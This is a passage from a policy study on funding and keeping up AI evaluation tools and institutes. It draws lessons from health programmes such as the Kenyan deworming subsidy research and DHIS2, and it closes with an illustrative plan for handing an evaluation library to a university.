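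The study's most important rule for the question of funding is that a philanthropic grant counts as controlled by the evaluator, because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period. Sunbird AI therefore earned a "high" rating even though its work depends on the grant's renewal. The rule is sensible for judging whether a donor can interfere with one study, but too generous for judging whether the evaluator will still be working in three years. The assumption that donors can't withdraw at will also doesn't always hold, as the sudden American withdrawal from the Demographic and Health Surveys showed. A stricter rule would lower Sunbird AI's rating and make project funding look worse.

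Some philanthropic funding avoids this weakness. METR has kept its time-horizon series going mostly on large, flexible donations. The study's argument therefore applies most strongly to short grants for particular pieces of work, and much less to core funding from donors.

A state mandate is also not enough by itself. According to the study, Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but there is no public record of dedicated computing power. A lack of computing power may be why the institute wrote tasks for others to run.

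### What a state mandate secures

A mandate gives an institute a reason to keep testing after any one project ends. In Britain it has also brought several years of planned funding, early access to models and the attention of a prime minister, who reads the institute's warnings aloud in Parliament. Such attention makes warnings more useful, and few grant-funded evaluators could expect it.

An institute's mandate does not determine how much it can do or whether it may publish. The American centre still tests models, but within a year and without a vote in Congress it has lost its leader, its public reports and some of its independence from the White House. Britain's longer budget plans make a sudden collapse less likely, though a new government could change them.

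Cooperation between institutes may be less secure than the institutes themselves. The United States helped lead the first joint test, contributed only comments to the second and did not take part in the third. Biden left office between the first and second tests, although the study does not establish that this was the reason. The network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025. It published three tests in nine months but had published no more by October 2026.

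Putting the American centre into law would make it harder to abolish, but Congress could still underfund it. USAID's basis in law did not save its programmes. The law would protect more of the centre's value if it also gave the director a fixed term and required the centre to publish its test results, except for dangerous details. Congress and the public would then at least notice if a future administration stopped the testing or ignored the results.

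## What the cases share and where AI differs from health

The government institutes are the last of the ten cases, four from health and six from AI. In the table, "regular user" means a person or organisation that would soon notice if the work stopped.

| Case | Payer | Owner | Regular user | Capacity to adapt | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety benchmarks | Mostly project grants and authors' employers | Usually the authors | Often nobody the authors know of | Low | Many stale, some broken |
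| Inspect Evals | UK institute, with small gifts | Unclear: a contractor maintains code that the British government hosts | Government institutes, METR, researchers | High | Running, but authors look after new tests |
| SMS for Life | Donors | No lasting owner | Few, as district managers made little use of the data | Low | Closed in 2015 |
| Avahan | Gates Foundation, then India's government | Government AIDS agencies | People at high risk of HIV | Moderate | Core services survived the handover, then suffered when government money stopped |
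| DHIS2 | Donors and governments | Ministries own their systems, Oslo maintains the core | Clinics and ministries | High | National system in 76 countries, with a smaller core team |
| Demographic and Health Surveys | USAID, then mainly the Gates Foundation | Countries own the data, a contractor runs the programme | Governments, UN agencies, researchers | Moderate, and slow by design | Smaller, with money until June 2028 |
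| AILuminate | Member companies and sponsors | MLCommons | AI companies | High on paper | Running, two years old |
| METR's time-horizon series | Large donors | METR | Researchers who follow AI progress | High | Running, but tasks soon become too easy |
| AI Incident Database | Charities, with sponsors since 2026 | A small nonprofit | Researchers | Moderate, with few editors | Running since 2020, with backlogs |
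| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Governments | Officials, and the companies they test | High in Britain, uncertain in the US | UK institute growing, US centre no longer publishes its reports |

### Six explanations of survival

The foundation's nine or so years of funding helped Avahan by giving it time to fail at a small handover before attempting a large one. But one donor supported the Demographic and Health Surveys for forty years and then withdrew in about a month, while the AI Incident Database has outlived several small grants. A long grant gives an organisation more time to find its next funder, but someone still has to use that time to search for one.

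The number of funders matters less than whether they are likely to leave together. Having several funders protected six of the household surveys when American funding ended, but SMS for Life closed despite having several donors over its life. Suppose each of two funders has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year. If their decisions are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If both react to the same event, such as a recession, it could be close to 20%. Several of DHIS2's donors cut back at once, so it had less protection than its number of donors suggested.

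The best evidence for user ownership also comes from DHIS2, since the ministries' systems stayed online when the American government's database went offline. METR is a counterexample, because donors have kept its series going although no user owns it. The American testing centre shows that user ownership isn't enough, because the US government both owns the centre and uses its tests, yet the centre has lost its permanent director and its public reports.

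Fitting into existing systems helped Avahan, which joined a national programme that already ran similar projects. SMS for Life, however, never connected to Tanzania's health information system. The household surveys are the exception. National agencies ran them and the UN relied on them, but the US withdrew its support for reasons that had little to do with how well they worked. A team can't stop a government from cancelling aid by making its tool fit better. Nwaozuru and colleagues found a similar split in African health programmes, where the factors that helped were mostly local and the main barriers were structural.

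DHIS2 and METR both survived partly by changing. SMS for Life kept the same interface for six years while Tanzania's treatment policy changed. But Jigsaw retrained Perspective API from time to time and is closing it this month anyway. Much of the household surveys' value came from changing slowly. When people use a tool to compare results over time, changing it helps only if they can still compare new results with old ones.

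Preparing a handover helps when a programme has to change owners and the new owner has money for it, but it can't make anyone willing to take the programme over. Avahan is the main case for preparation. DHIS2's core software has lasted for decades without any handover, and SMS for Life closed even though the ministry had agreed in writing to take over on a set date.

No single explanation fits all ten cases. In the pattern with the fewest exceptions, the same organization needs the results regularly and has its own money to pay for them. The UK institute and many of the ministries that run DHIS2 meet both conditions, while most public benchmarks meet neither.

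Even this pattern could be a coincidence. Six explanations, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and ten cases can't cover them all. The explanations also tend to occur together, and DHIS2 has nearly all of them. Cause and effect could run the other way, since a successful programme attracts payers and willing owners. All ten cases left enough records to study, which most failed projects probably don't. Some of the outcomes are also provisional. Two years after its pilot, SMS for Life was expanding across Tanzania and would have counted as a success.

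Funders could get better evidence by running an experiment. They could take 100 benchmarks that still have users, pay for the upkeep of a random half for two years, and then check which of the 100 still run and who uses them. The upkeep would cost about £300,000 in total, at £3,000 per benchmark per year, which is roughly what Inspect Evals would cost per evaluation on a full budget. Development economists have run similar experiments on health programmes, including one that directly tested the idea that aid projects should become financially self-sustaining.

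### Deworming in Kenya and the case for permanent subsidy

In *The Illusion of Sustainability* (2007), the economists Kremer and Miguel studied a programme against intestinal worms in Busia, a poor farming district in western Kenya. Children pick up the worms from contaminated soil and water. Cheap pills kill them, but children soon catch more, so schools have to repeat the treatment about twice a year for as long as the worms are around.

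A Dutch nonprofit, ICS Africa, ran the programme with Kenya's health ministry in 75 primary schools with more than 30,000 pupils. Fifty of the schools had free treatment from 1998 or 1999. The nonprofit's policy was to ask communities to share the costs, to make projects sustainable and give people a sense of ownership, so in 2001 it introduced a fee in 25 of those schools, chosen at random. Families paid $0.40, or $1.30 where the children needed a second drug. This came to just over $0.30 per child, about a fifth of what the treatment cost.

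That year, 75% of households got the drugs in schools where they were free, compared with 19% in schools that charged a fee. Children with worms were no more likely to pay than children without them, so the fee did not direct the drugs to those who needed them most. Families with several children at the school paid less per child, but the fee reduced treatment about as much for them, so people were put off by having to pay at all.

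The fee also saved very little money, because staff had to visit each school however many children took the pills. Kremer and Miguel put the public cost at $1.478 per treated child without a fee and $1.374 with one. A public budget of $1,000 would therefore cover:

- without a fee: 1,000 ÷ 1.478 = 677 children
- with a fee: 1,000 ÷ 1.374 = 728 children, whose families pay about $218 between them

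The fee costs families $218 in total and makes it possible to treat 51 more children, or about $4.26 for each extra child. Treating the same children with public money would cost about a third as much.

The programme tried two other ways to reduce its dependence on drugs or donors. Teachers and visiting staff taught pupils to wash their hands, wear shoes and avoid infected water. A year later, these pupils behaved no differently from pupils in schools that had not yet had the lessons. The lessons cost almost as much per child as a nearby Tanzanian programme spent on buying and delivering drugs. Staff also asked a random group of pupils in advance whether they would take the pills. Nearly all said yes, but they were no more likely to take them than pupils who had not been asked.

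Kremer and Miguel explain these results by an externality. They estimate that about three-quarters of the benefit of treating a child goes to other people, who are then less likely to catch worms. Families gave little weight to that benefit, and those who knew more people at the schools that had started early were less likely to accept treatment, probably because they had heard that the benefit to their own child was small. A temporary subsidy therefore can't create lasting demand, so governments or donors have to keep paying for treatment.

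Kremer and Miguel make the same argument about other local public goods. In a water project in the same area, donors stopped maintaining wells and trained village committees to do it. Ten years later, 43% of the wells were useless. They suggest that donors who worry about upkeep should endow a fund for it instead of relying on volunteers. They think aid agencies prefer to promise self-sufficiency because a one-off gift with permanent benefits is easy to sell to donors who can't check the claim. Center for Global Development's *Unintended Consequences from Pushing for Sustainability of HIV/AIDS Programs* (2008) describes research in Malawi that found similarly "dismaying outcomes" when donors expected community groups to become self-sufficient.

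Repairing a shared evaluation library is like deworming in that most of the benefit goes to other people. But families in Busia were very poor, while AI companies and governments could easily afford a fee for a test they need. Kremer and Miguel's argument is therefore strongest for tools that students, small laboratories and researchers in poorer countries use, and weakest for audits of leading companies.

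### Replies to the Kenyan study

A temporary subsidy can create lasting demand for some products. *Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products* (Dupas, 2014) reports an experiment with a new type of bed net in the same district. Households received vouchers for a randomly assigned price, from nothing to $3.80. A year later, households in four of the six areas could buy another net for $2.30. Those who had paid $0.75 or less the first time were 7.2 percentage points more likely to buy, an increase of about half. They had slept under the net and learned that it was comfortable.

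Dupas also points out that the deworming study had no group that faced the fee without first having free treatment. More than 19% of such families might have paid, because they would not yet have learned how little their own children gained. This changes how to interpret the 19%, but it supports the view that a free trial won't make people pay for deworming. A benchmark could resemble either product. A company may keep paying for a test that helps it catch faults before release, while a test that mainly informs the public will probably always need a subsidy.

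Other researchers have disputed the benefits of deworming itself. In *Reanalysis of health and educational impacts of a school-based deworming program*, Aiken, Davey and colleagues re-analysed the data from the earlier study behind the three-quarters figure and raised questions about the strength of the evidence for benefits to other people. Hicks, Kremer and Miguel (2015), in *Deworming externalities and schooling impacts in Kenya*, replied that the re-analysis strongly supported those benefits. The wider argument continues, as Croke, Hamory and colleagues (2024) explain in *Meta-analysis and public policy*. The World Health Organization recommends treating everyone where more than 20% are infected, but recent Cochrane reviews of the trials endorse treatment only for people known to have worms. Kremer and Miguel co-wrote both the 2015 and 2024 defences of deworming. If the benefits to others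 are small, the case for a permanent subsidy is weaker, but the effect of the fee is not in doubt.

The later history of deworming suggests that a permanent subsidy need not come from donors. According to Evidence Action's *Where We Work*, India's government spends tens of millions of dollars a year on a national deworming day that reaches over 180 million children. Foreign donors have paid for technical help, and *Lookback* (2025), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes about $10 million in grants for it since 2013. In five states with government figures, coverage rose from about 55% to 80% within three years, though GiveWell can't tell how much of that rise would have happened anyway.

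Evidence Action's staff often help in simple ways, such as working out when a contract for pills will expire and reminding officials to order more. One official had 20 health programmes to look after and was glad of the support. The nonprofit expects all the Indian state programmes to run without its help by March 2027, according to *Evidence Action*, an annual review reposted by Effective Altruism New Zealand. GiveWell had estimated a 40% chance that two large states would still need money after 2027.

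Kenya has found the transition harder. Devex's *Held hostage* reports that funding for the national deworming programme stopped after its first year because of a wider budget dispute, although the government and donors broadly supported the programme. Kenya's Ministry of Education, Science and Technology later aimed for full government funding by 2022, but at the end of 2025 Evidence Action was still looking for a way to end its support. In March 2026, officials in western Kenya were discussing how to pay for work on worms and other neglected diseases after cuts in British and American aid, according to Capital FM's *Funding freeze threatens fight against neglected diseases in western Kenya* (2026). Tanzania had no planned transition. Evidence Action's *Tanzania’s next chapter* describes how American money for this work ended in early 2025, after which the country moved deworming to its districts.

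"Self-sufficient" can therefore mean that a government pays or that families do. When a government takes over the cost, as in India, children still get their pills free, but when families have to pay, most stop taking them. AI funders who ask a grantee for a sustainability plan should say which kind of self-sufficiency they mean.

### Speed and the company under test

Doctors have used albendazole, the main deworming drug, on people since the 1980s, and it still works, whereas METR's tasks became too easy for AI models within months. An AI funder that tries to preserve a particular test may therefore be preserving the wrong thing. The team, its access to models and its records of past results have to last. In that respect, AI evaluation is more like deworming than vaccination, because the problem keeps coming back and the work has to start again.

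Ownership by the user is also riskier in AI, because a company that owns a safety test can use it to improve its own score, whereas a health ministry that owns its data system can use it to improve care. The difference is one of degree, since governments also want to report good results. GiveWell found large discrepancies between India's official deworming coverage and independent surveys, although neither source was consistently higher. The health cases suggest that whoever needs a tool should pay for it and own it, but for AI safety tests it would be safer if companies paid and someone else owned them.

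AI evaluation tools also differ from health programs in how easily they can be copied. Each deworming treatment costs up to $0.50, and every child needs a separate one. Another copy of an evaluation library costs almost nothing, so anyone can preserve the code after its maintainers leave, and a new team can continue from there. No one could have restarted Avahan that way. But easy copying also lets people use a tool without contributing to it, and it doesn't preserve the knowledge of why the maintainers scored an answer in a certain way. Owners of private tests like AILuminate have to prevent copying.

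### More money and few people to allocate it

Health programmes are losing donors, while AI safety funders have more money than they can easily give away. Hazell, a former grantmaker, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants and expected them to direct more than $1 billion in 2026. That is between $17 million and $33 million per person, or roughly $350,000 to $700,000 per working week. At that rate, an investigator would have less than a day to spend on a $50,000 maintenance grant. Hazell saw plausible proposals wait too long or fail because nobody had time to assess them.

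Such a system will tend to miss small maintenance grants. In April 2026, *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced a public database of projects that need money and a $1 million round of grants of $5,000 to $50,000, with decisions in weeks. Brooks observes that outsiders can't tell whether a project has enough money or needs $30,000 to survive another quarter, a problem the database could fix. But a library with a budget of £360,000 (about $485,000) would need ten of the largest grants every year, and its staff would spend much of their time applying.

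With this much money available, funders could take up Kremer and Miguel's suggestion of an endowment. If a fund can safely spend 4% of its value each year, £360,000 a year requires:

£360,000 ÷ 0.04 = £9 million

That is about $12 million, or 3% of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026 alone. One decision would replace dozens of renewals. The endowment could outlast the tool's usefulness, so it should go to a body that is free to spend it on whichever tests are currently worth maintaining.

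### Maintenance by AI agents

AI agents could make all of this cheaper. In 2026 the Inspect Evals maintainers were already using coding agents for routine repairs, and METR's results suggest that agents should be good at them. Nine of the published benchmarks that Chu and colleagues tested needed repairs, each within a four-hour limit. The best public models have a time horizon of 27 hours. If METR's curve has a slope of 1, their chance of success on a four-hour task is:

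P = 1 / (1 + 4/27) = 87%

This is only a rough guide, because a computer can check the answers to METR's tasks. It is similarly easy to check whether a repaired benchmark's code runs, but harder to check whether the benchmark still measures the same thing.

Agents would need to save only about a third of the work to make up for the Inspect Evals team's 2025 shortage of engineering time, but the maintainers' public documentation doesn't give the actual saving.

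METR found that agents are less useful for deciding what to test next. Using a company's model to repair a test of that company's models also creates a conflict of interest. A maintainer could reduce this conflict by using another developer's model and requiring a person to approve any scoring change.

### An illustrative handover plan

The following plan is hypothetical. A foundation has been paying for a shared library of 120 evaluations that costs £360,000 a year. The foundation wants to stop funding it after three years and hand it to a university. The table shows who pays the running costs.

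| Year | What happens | Foundation | Government institute | Pool of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The university signs an agreement, hires a lead maintainer and works beside the old team | £360,000 | – | – |
| 2 | The university takes over half the evaluations, then runs everything for a trial month | £240,000 | £120,000 | – |
| 3 | The university runs the library, and the old team answers questions | £60,000 | £240,000 | £60,000 |
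| 4 | The foundation has left | – | £240,000 | £120,000 |

The institute's final share is only slightly more than the annualised value of the UK institute's autumn 2025 contract for Inspect Evals. Six organisations paying £20,000 each could fill the pool. AI companies could join, but they would have no vote on which tests the library keeps.

The foundation also pays £60,000 a year into a reserve and, in years 2 and 3, £30,000 a year for a part-time handover manager, which Avahan lacked in its first round. Its total cost is:

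£660,000 + £180,000 + £60,000 = £900,000

Three more years of full funding would cost £1.08 million, and the library would still have no new payer. The reserve of £180,000 covers six months of running costs, or nine months if only the institute stops paying. The university may use the reserve for late or missing payments but not for new tests.

During the trial month in year 2, the old team gives no help. If the university answers fewer than 80% of bug reports within three days, the partners find out why and repeat the trial before the old team steps back. The partners check again six months and two years after the foundation leaves, because Avahan's worst funding problems came well after the handover.

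The archive protects users if the plan fails. Every three months, the university deposits the code, the exact versions of other software, the models' answers and the graders' decisions with two other institutions. It also deposits the private questions in encrypted form, and a separate body holds the key. If nobody at the university responds for 90 days, the two institutions may publish a warning and invite another team to take over.

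The last part is a retirement rule. Each year, the university reviews every evaluation and retires it if it no longer separates the leading models, if its answers have leaked, or if it has had no known user for 12 months. Retired tests stay in the archive with a notice giving the reason, and a few easy ones remain in use as minimum checks. Without this rule, a library that added 30 evaluations a year would have 210 after three years, and the money for each would fall from £3,000 to about £1,700.

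The pool is the weakest part of the plan, because the other large users of Inspect Evals did not replace the money the UK institute cut. If the pool raised nothing, the shortfalls of £60,000 in year 3 and £120,000 in year 4 would use up the reserve by the end of year 4. The university would then have to cut a third of its spending or persuade the institute to pay for everything.
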